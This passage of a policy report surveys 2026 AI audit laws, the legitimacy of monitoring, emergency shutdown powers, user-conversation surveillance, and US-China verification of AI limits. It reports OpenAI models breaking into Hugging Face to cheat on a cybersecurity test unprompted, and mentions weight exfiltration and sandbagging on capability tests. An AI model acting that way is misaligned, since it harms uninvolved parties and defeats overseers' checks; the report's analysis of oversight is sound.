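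The law also requires each developer to publish a safety framework, but the developer sets its own thresholds for considering a model dangerous. An auditor can object if the developer ignores those thresholds, but has less legal basis for objecting that they are too high. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although no such standards exist yet for frontier AI.

A company that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the higher amount is less than 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of missing an audit may matter more than the penalty. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

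Outside the United States, Cooley points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes. That timing would suit AI models better than a fixed annual audit, because a developer can release several versions in a year.

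California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards and to set up a process for designating independent verification organizations. The framework is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author. Under an early version of the bill, if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Legislators removed this rule, so companies lost an incentive to seek certification, but a lenient certifier can no longer help them defend a lawsuit.

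From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will prohibit unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version, explained that the bill would prepare for audits that a later law might require. The timing is awkward because Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, when California may have only just finished its work on standards and its registry may still be a year away.

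Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, which the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider in early 2027.

The ASSURE Act would go furthest. The Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) argues that the public should not have to rely on companies' willingness to share information, since it is unclear whether even the Hugging Face attack met the reporting threshold in SB 53. The bill would assign evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and let a state office issue emergency orders. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a companion bill, SB 27, which would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power and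 to have an independent party verify them.

Congress could override much of this. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own rules for frontier developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Illinois tried to protect its audits from a weaker federal rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says a developer can satisfy the state law by following a federal standard only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous. But a federal law that overrode the Illinois law would override this condition too.

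The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins. The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek reported in December that nobody had formally introduced the draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft has supporters in both parties, but that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release.

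OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including the audit requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that the company had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. The endorsement makes a federal audit law more likely, though OpenAI would also benefit from one national rule instead of several state ones.

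### What six companies promised the White House

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the White House accord creates no new legal requirements, and that President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

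The accord describes four layers of control. A company sets up controls on its models during training and use, including some to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Such a committee could help an auditor whose findings annoyed the managers, but it still answers to the company's board.

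In December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise to hire an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December, a month before it needs the standards the auditor would use to judge its controls.

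## What makes monitoring legitimate

A company agrees to an audit when it signs a contract with the auditor, but a government inspector may not need the company's agreement. Some monitoring also reaches people who had no real chance to refuse, such as users whose conversations a company scans for threats. An authority is legitimate when the people subject to it, or affected by it, have good reason to accept its decisions, including ones they dislike.

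### Legitimate, effective and legal

Monitoring can be effective and legal without being legitimate. Suppose an AI company secretly passed every conversation about explosives to the police, who caught several bombers as a result. This might be legal in the United States, because the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches restricts the government and generally does not apply to a private company acting on its own initiative. But a chemistry student whose homework questions ended up in a police file would have good reason to object, because nobody had warned students that this could happen or given them a way to correct the record.

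An inspectorate can also have a good claim to legitimacy but be ineffective. A parliament might create one after open debate and require it to publish reports and hear appeals, yet fail to staff it with anyone who understands frontier models. The public would have reason to accept its authority at first, but less reason with each failure it missed.

### Who has a say, how decisions are made and whom they serve

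In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say in the decisions that bind them, for example through elections. Output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve those people's problems. A monitor can be effective without having output legitimacy if its work serves somebody else. For example, it might reliably catch spies stealing a company's secrets but ignore harm to the public.

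Vivien Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how officials reach their decisions. They should work competently, explain themselves, act openly and listen to people outside government. Schmidt argues that good results and a strong public say can each partly make up for weakness in the other, but that a good process cannot make up for the lack of either. A corrupt or closed process, however, can discredit both.

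*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, 2006) sets out a more demanding test for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which no electorate chooses directly. To pass it, a body needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must also respect basic human rights, do better than the feasible alternatives and live up to its own stated aims and procedures. It must give outsiders the information they need to judge all this, and let independent groups challenge its goals as well as its performance. The paper also distinguishes having the right to rule from being widely believed to have it, so a poll showing that most people trust an AI regulator would not be enough to show that the regulator is legitimate.

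The philosopher Seth Lazar applies similar ideas to AI. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, he asks what ends a power serves, how its holders use it and whether they are the right people to hold it. A good answer to one question does not excuse a bad answer to another. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2024) argues that people who govern through computer systems owe explanations to the whole political community, not only to the person affected by a decision, because the community needs to be able to work out for itself whether those people are using their power properly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Eva Erman and Markus Furendal (2022) object that much discussion of AI governance focuses on good outcomes and neglects procedure. They argue that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum.

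### The argument for inspecting AI companies

These standards apply to a monitor that already exists. Whether anyone may inspect an unwilling AI company in the first place depends on an argument with four steps:

1. Frontier developers impose serious risks on people who have not agreed to them.
2. Anyone who imposes such a risk owes those people credible assurance that it is under control.
3. A company cannot give that assurance alone.
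4. An outside body may therefore inspect the company.

The attack on Hugging Face is a clear case of an imposed risk. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, OpenAI's models broke in to cheat on a cybersecurity test without being told to, and Hugging Face had begun containing the intrusion before it learned that OpenAI was responsible. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test.

The argument for inspection needs only a duty to control risk, and drivers already have such duties, including driving tests and insurance. A critic could answer that ordinary life is full of risks nobody agreed to. Drivers endanger pedestrians, who also benefit from cars, and most people may benefit from AI in the same way. This is a good reason not to ban an activity merely because some people have not consented to its risks, but it does not remove the duty to control them.

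There is more room to dispute how serious the risks are. In *SB 1047* (2024), California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted current and former employees of AI companies who warned of harms ranging from misinformation to human extinction. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites more concrete events, including apparent attempts by individuals to create biological weapons with AI products. Those attempts and the 2026 break-ins justify some inspection. They are weaker evidence of extinction risk, so they cannot by themselves justify the most intrusive monitoring.

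The threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to be careful, because it has to pay for any damage it does, and no official needs to look inside it. People who accept that the risks are serious may therefore still prefer to rely on lawsuits. They work well for moderate harms with a known cause but badly for very large ones, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most $50 million, or 5% of that. Compensation is also useless to people who have died. People exposed to such risks need assurance before any harm occurs.

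A company might try to provide the assurance itself by publishing its test results and promising that they are honest. California's SB 53 already makes some of these promises enforceable by barring developers from lying about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage them (AI Safety Newsletter, *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*). That makes a company's statements more credible, but a penalty deters lying only if somebody has a fair chance of discovering the lie. A company can also mislead people by publishing accurate results from the wrong tests. Cryptographic proofs would be harder to fake, but an outsider still has to check them and decide whether they prove anything important. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) similarly argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional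 faith".

The last step needs more support than the others. Even if a company owes the public assurance that only an outsider can provide, that does not entitle every outsider to demand entry. A self-appointed inspector would have no more right to read a developer's files than a neighbour has to search a driver's car. Inspection also exposes trade secrets and the private messages of staff. Legislators can address these objections by choosing the inspector, limiting the search to what the assurance requires and providing a remedy for abuse. The argument therefore supports inspection by an authorised body with a defined task. A power to halt the company's work would need a separate justification.

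Another question is which legislature should give the authorisation. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts, US states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. A state can speak for its own voters with more authority than a company can. Its claim is weaker when its rules determine which models people elsewhere can use, because those people can't vote in its elections.

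### A government test with secret results

In June 2026, the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, which directed federal agencies to assess how advanced models could help with cyberattacks and cyberdefence. According to Legis1, the order called for a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and a voluntary 30-day review before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch.

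The administration finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished in September. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for information. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, described the allegation that the administration could use the framework to hide manipulation and corruption. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

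The tests have some input legitimacy because an elected president ordered them, though Congress did not vote on them. They may also have good results. If officials find that a model can break into power stations and the developer quietly fixes this before release, the public is safer. But the public cannot know whether that has happened, or whether officials overlooked a serious flaw because they favoured the company. A process this closed can discredit even good results, according to Schmidt's account, and it denies outsiders the information they need to object, according to Buchanan and Keohane's.

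Officials have good reasons to keep some things secret. A published list of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and a developer that knew the test questions could prepare for them. These reasons justify withholding the questions and the unfixed flaws, but not the rules for choosing models, the names of the responsible agencies or the number of models that failed. For example, the European Commission can hide its evaluators' activity from a provider, but it published the regulation that gives it this power.

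The tests need more justification than their voluntary status suggests. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If a developer feels unable to release a model without the government's approval, the government can in effect block the release, but the developer would have no formal refusal to challenge in court.

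The government could address much of this without revealing anything useful to an attacker. It could publish the procedure and yearly totals, give the full results to congressional committees and cleared independent reviewers, and release more detail once developers have fixed the flaws.

### An official who can halt a training run

Several proposals from 2026 would go beyond testing and let officials stop a model. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), it would also require companies to be able to shut down their own models and cut off dangerous accounts, and to report to the Department of Homeland Security when they did. In November, three members of the House published an outline of a broader bill,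 the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A day earlier, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended an emergency power for the state.

| Proposal | When officials could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain emergencies | Order a company to shut down a model |
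| SAFE AI Act outline | A "serious and immediate danger" | Stop a dangerous model |
| California's recommendations | An emergency | Order an immediate shutdown |
| California's ASSURE Act | An emergency, such as a critical safety incident | Suspend a model's training, use or release, or require information |

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgment, and that summaries of the proposals do not specify what evidence would meet them. An official would have to decide under pressure, perhaps based on a monitor's alert or a pattern in a model's activations, both of which are often wrong. A list of exact triggers would be more predictable, but it would miss dangers nobody had foreseen. Lawmakers could combine fixed triggers with judgment by listing some events that automatically justify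 an emergency order, such as a model copying its weights to an outside server, and requiring written reasons for any other order.

The strength of evidence required should also depend on what the order stops. A developer that saves its progress regularly can pause a training run and continue it later. If the run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a mistaken three-day pause wastes about $14.4 million in computing time, plus whatever lead the developer loses to its rivals. The developer could recover from that, and a legislature could decide to compensate it. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks use could harm people outside the dispute. A weaker suspicion could therefore justify a short pause in training, while a general shutdown would need much better evidence or a danger that is already unfolding.

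An order issued within an hour cannot have much public input, so its legitimacy depends on what lawmakers settled beforehand and what happens afterwards. A legislature can debate the power in advance and name who may use it. The order could expire after, say, 72 hours unless an independent judge or panel renewed it, and the government would have to present stronger evidence for each renewal. The official who issued the order would publish the reasons as soon as this was safe. Requiring two officials from different agencies to agree would make abuse harder but cause some delay.

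Expiry dates prevent a temporary order from quietly becoming a permanent ban, but they offer less protection against an official who acts in bad faith, because even three days can ruin a product launch. Regular drills would also help. Without them, officials may discover during an emergency that a shutdown order does not work or that it disables services they meant to protect.

Newsweek reported that California's SB 27 would let the state's Office of Emergency Services limit the computing power that developers devote to frontier research, delay the internal use of models that automate such research, and set a minimum share of computing power for reducing risk. These decisions could shape the industry for years, but they aren't urgent, so the agency should have time to publish its evidence, hear objections and wait for a vote before making them.

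### A company that reads conversations

Monitoring users raises harder questions, because they are usually innocent and often confiding something private. How long developers keep conversations depends on the product and on whether something looks suspicious. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms, for instance, allow it to keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated classifiers flag it, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Helping people when they need it most* that a small team of human reviewers examines conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and can ban their accounts. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may inform the police. It wrote that it was not reporting self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

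Some of what a company wants to know does not require staff to read conversations. Anthropic's Clio, described by Tamkin and colleagues (2024) in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use*, looks for patterns across many users:

1. A Claude model reads a sample of conversations and summarises each one, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers and groups summaries with similar meanings.
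3. Claude writes a title and description for each group, again without private details. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations.
4. Claude checks the descriptions for private information that got through, and arranges the groups into broader categories.
5. Staff browse the categories instead of the conversations.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts writing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation looked like a clear violation, but the accounts used similar prompts.

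Clio protects privacy partly by ignoring small groups, so it may discard the conversation of one person planning a murder. It can show a company that a type of scam is spreading, but it can't replace a system that examines individual conversations. Users still have to trust that Claude removes identifying details and that the company's staff trace a group back to individual accounts only when they have good reason.

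Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves before they can use some of its advanced models through its developer interface. A person submits a government identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. But the company can then link a legal name to everything the customer asks, which could endanger a dissident if the records leaked or a government demanded them. The checks also exclude people without accepted documents. Identity checks are easier to justify for a model's most dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in other people's software, than for help with an essay.

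A shooting in Canada caused a public dispute over when AI companies should report users to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account over violent content. It considered telling the police but did not, because it decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later told Canadian ministers that it had changed its reporting criteria and would have reported the account under the new ones.

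The case shows the harm a high threshold can allow, but not how many innocent people a lower one would bring to the attention of the police. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning serious violence. A review process that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only one innocent user in 10,000 would send the police 450 true reports and about 50,000 false ones. Those wrongly reported would include novelists, worried parents and people with intrusive thoughts. A police visit can be frightening or even dangerous, especially for somebody in a mental health crisis.

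Monitoring may also deter people from asking lawful questions, a harm that counts of false reports don't include. *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (Penney, 2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in June 2013. Other events could have affected the numbers, but the drop is consistent with people avoiding lawful reading when they think the state may be watching. People who avoid raising sensitive subjects with a monitored chatbot might include someone with violent thoughts who could have been talked out of them.

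Psychotherapists face a similar conflict. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The rule overrides confidentiality in a narrow set of cases. An AI company may know nothing about a user beyond the text, so it has reason to require at least as much evidence as a therapist would. A specific target, access to a weapon and a date are together much stronger grounds for a report than an angry message. When the signs are weaker, the company could direct the user to help, have a trained person make contact or close the account.

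Current practice does poorly on all three standards. Users accept the company's terms, but few read them, and potential victims have no say. A person the company reports may never learn of it and so have no chance to correct a mistake. The public cannot judge the results unless companies publish how many people they report and how many of those reports the police find justified. A law that set the threshold for reporting someone would give voters some say and spare a company's safety staff from deciding alone how much privacy to trade for public safety.

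### Who watches the monitors

A right of appeal helps only people who know about the decision. A developer will notice an order to stop training and can go to court. But if a company gives a user's conversations to the police, it needs to tell the user, though it may have to wait until the investigation is over. In both cases, someone independent of the original decision should hear the appeal and be able to see the evidence, even if the public cannot.

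Monitors also need limits on what they do with the data they collect. In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. Users who had deleted a conversation had no part in that dispute. A company's promise to use safety logs only for safety does not bind a court. Keeping less data and deleting it sooner protects users more reliably, although investigators will sometimes find that a record they need is gone. Similarly, officials who enter a company to look for dangerous models should not be free to pass unrelated staff messages to tax or immigration authorities.

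Whistleblowers can reveal what neither a company nor its overseer wants to publish. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found protections for them in all the frameworks it compared except New York's RAISE Act and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises by companies. The Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan says the ASSURE Act would strengthen California's protections. The act would also require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government within 24 hours, or within an hour if lives were at imminent risk. These laws mainly protect people inside AI companies. An official who discovers that a government test has been suppressed also needs protection, which is much harder to provide when the work is classified.

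Oversight can also help the companies it is supposed to restrain. Large developers can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than new competitors, and they may help write the standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, rejects this objection to the ASSURE Act and SB 27 because their meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This argument is persuasive for the bills' heaviest duties, but Mowshowitz also notes that the ASSURE Act would lower its threshold for covered models to 10²⁵ computing operations, so some smaller developers would have to meet its lighter duties. Lawmakers could check whether the rules entrench large developers by counting how many new developers cross the threshold each year and how much they spend on compliance.

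Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but admits that a year earlier the fear that officials would implement such a bill badly or too aggressively would have ruled out an endorsement. Mowshowitz now considers that risk worth taking because AI may soon automate its own research. People who are less convinced by that forecast still have reason to worry about how officials would implement the bill.

There is already evidence that a government might use oversight for partisan ends. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon from treating Anthropic as a risk to its supply chain, after finding that the measure was probably retaliation for the company's public disagreement with the government. An official with the power to halt training could punish a critic more quickly and cite secret evidence to justify it.

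Testing bodies are also exposed to political pressure. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told a body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing its findings on leading models. By November, the department's testing centre, CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division.

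Informal reporting does not prove that anyone changed a test result. But a private request to a tester leaves little for Congress and the courts to examine, unlike the published orders through which an elected president can direct policy. A law could give the centre's director a fixed term, require a record of every contact with the White House about a particular model, and let the director publish a finding without anyone's permission. It could also let a different agency decide whether to halt a model, so that no single appointee could both produce the evidence and act on it.

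## Monitoring between states

A government can order a company on its own territory to admit inspectors, but nobody can order the United States or China to do so. An agreement between them to limit AI would need checks that both accept and neither controls.

### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose two countries promise not to train models above a certain size. Each may prefer both keeping the promise to both breaking it, but the worst outcome for either is to keep it while the other secretly breaks it. As Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), such states may have to give up a deal they both want. Verification, meaning any process states can use to assess each other's compliance, could make the deal possible.

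If an American agency did all the checking, China could suspect it of hiding American violations or of spying. The United States would have the same worries about a Chinese agency. Self-reporting by each country does not replace outside checks, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes.

A promise to "develop AI safely" is too vague to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn such goals into concrete claims. An agreement might include claims about where a country's chips are, how large its training runs have been, which tests a model has undergone and what people use it for.

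### Counting and locating chips

Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record new chips at the factory and track them to a declared data centre.

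Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though some of those chips may be in unknown locations. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can reveal a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100 chips, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These limits rest mainly on one analysis of satellite images, which detected every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government could disguise a large site.

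How much a hidden site matters depends on the agreement's limit on training compute. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but only three days for one of 10²⁴. Proposed bans start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The lowest figure comes from a draft agreement by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), and 100 H100s in a container could exceed it within ten months. Better algorithms would make hidden sites a bigger problem by reducing the computation that developers need.

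A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the reply must have come from within 300 kilometres. A cheat can delay a reply to seem further away but cannot speed it up to seem closer. However, anyone who extracts the key can put a different device near the server and have it answer for the chip.

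### Inspecting a data centre

Inspectors would begin with a government's list of its data centres and chips. They would visit each site, count the chips, compare the total with factory records and install cameras to show whether anyone removes the equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that governments could start these inspections immediately if they granted access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers inspections ready to use, but says they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

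Some checks need fewer visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours in which the auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. An auditor could also ask an owner to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. An owner who had secretly passed those chips on could not return them.

Counting chips does not show what they are computing. If no other method gives enough assurance, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors switch the chips off and keep checking that they stay off. At known sites, a complete halt would therefore be easier to verify than a rule that allows some training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that governments be able to impose such a halt.

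Scher and Thiergart describe a less drastic option. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text of users' questions and answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors would have to examine the cables but would not need to see any code.

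### Recomputing samples of a training run

If an agreement allows training up to a limit, a developer has to show what its chips did. *SciCheck* (2026) sets out a method that lets one scientist check another's training run:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments. For each one, it saves the model's weights at the start and end and records which data it used.
2. It regularly publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of these records, so that it cannot change them later without detection.
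3. Only then does a random draw choose the segments to check. The developer could not have prepared just those segments, because it did not know which they would be.
4. The verifier loads the starting weights of each chosen segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the recorded end weights. Small differences are acceptable, because the same computation can come out slightly differently on different machines.

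The verifier can catch large-scale cheating without repeating much of the work. If 5% of the segments are false, the chance that 100 random checks miss all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 100 checks will miss it 99% of the time. This is less of a problem for a limit on training size, because a developer can't hide a large run in one short segment.

The verifier then adds up the chips' time. Over 30 days, 100,000 H100s provide 72 million chip-hours, enough for about 10²⁶ operations at the rate assumed above. If the developer accounts for 98% of those hours, the remaining 2% would allow about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. This accounting would be good evidence of compliance with a limit of 10²⁶ operations but useless for a limit of 10²⁴.

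A developer could not simply give its saved weights to a rival government, since they are the secret it most wants to protect. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a way to check sampled updates without disclosing the whole training record. Harack and colleagues propose repeating the work in a neutral data centre that both countries would build, inspect and guard, and that would release only the verdict.

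Both countries also need to trust the equipment that makes the records. China might suspect hidden functions in an American chip, and nobody can examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore see promise in separate devices attached to network cables. These can use older, simpler chips that the two countries could make together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a related method for recording all data that enters or leaves a cluster. The method cannot detect undeclared clusters.

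### Confirming a test without revealing it

Suppose China wants to know whether an American model can help design a biological weapon. The United States will not hand over the weights, and China will not reveal its questions. If both sides approved the software, the neutral data centre, or a sealed enclave like those proposed for company audits, could run the test and release only the score. A hash of the weights would let China check that the model in use is the one it tested.

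Each test score reveals something about a model, so a country allowed to run thousands of tests could piece together a detailed picture of its rival's model. An agreement would therefore have to limit the number of tests. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that cryptography can already prove facts to an outsider without revealing a model's weights or data, though such proofs are still inefficient for frontier models. Cryptography also cannot show whether a model that failed a test for a dangerous capability lacked that capability or was sandbagging.

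Scher and Thiergart suggest checking how people use a model by keeping its weights inside one well-guarded data centre and monitoring every copy that runs there. Military use is much harder to verify, because few armed forces would let a rival examine the software in their weapons.

### What could be ready, and when

The estimates below come mainly from Harack and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart. They count time from the start of serious work, so the dates get later for as long as governments do not fund that work.

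| Method | What it could check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Where declared chips are | Now, with the host's permission |
| Satellite images | Undeclared data centres above about 10 megawatts | Now |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That a site cannot join in a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Recorders on network cables | What a cluster computed | Possibly months for the first devices; more research for use at scale |
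| Tamper-proof processors added to existing chips | Whether a chip is doing its declared work | Up to two years to design and test one version |
| Recomputing samples in a neutral data centre | The size of training runs | A few years |
| Private tests of a model | Its score on a secret test | Basic versions soon; protection against a hostile state later |
| New functions built into chips | Location and workload | Several years |

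Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They expected verification of rules on AI weapons to remain limited even then.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Proposals for AI inspections often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn that these proposals often mix two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Arms control treaties let rivals check that each side is keeping to agreed limits on its weapons, and a US-Chinese agreement on AI would be more like these treaties.

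The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons holds for supply. A frontier model needs advanced chips, much as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Both inputs are scarce and few facilities can produce them, so inspectors can keep accounts of them and investigate a shortfall.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The agency now combines accounting and visits with satellite images and environmental samples. AI inspectors would likewise need several methods, because even perfect cameras in declared data centres would not reveal an undeclared one.

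The comparison with nuclear material fails once a model exists. Stolen uranium leaves a gap in the accounts, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the copy fits on ordinary storage devices. Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still not know that a second country has the model.

The comparison with nuclear inspections also fails for dual use. Uranium has both civilian and military uses, but inspectors can tell them apart by measuring enrichment. Most power stations use fuel enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has done only permitted work. To tell them apart, inspectors need records of the computation, which may contain commercial or military secrets.

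### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments agreed in May to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, and both governments then published statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both statements establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promise a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China said "in November 2026".

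The statements also use different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's statement calls it AI. The difference could matter if the channel needs a definition of an incident, since "super intelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people.

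The evidence from November is weaker because it consists mostly of statements by the leaders and their officials. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump said they had agreed that some guardrails were needed but gave no details.

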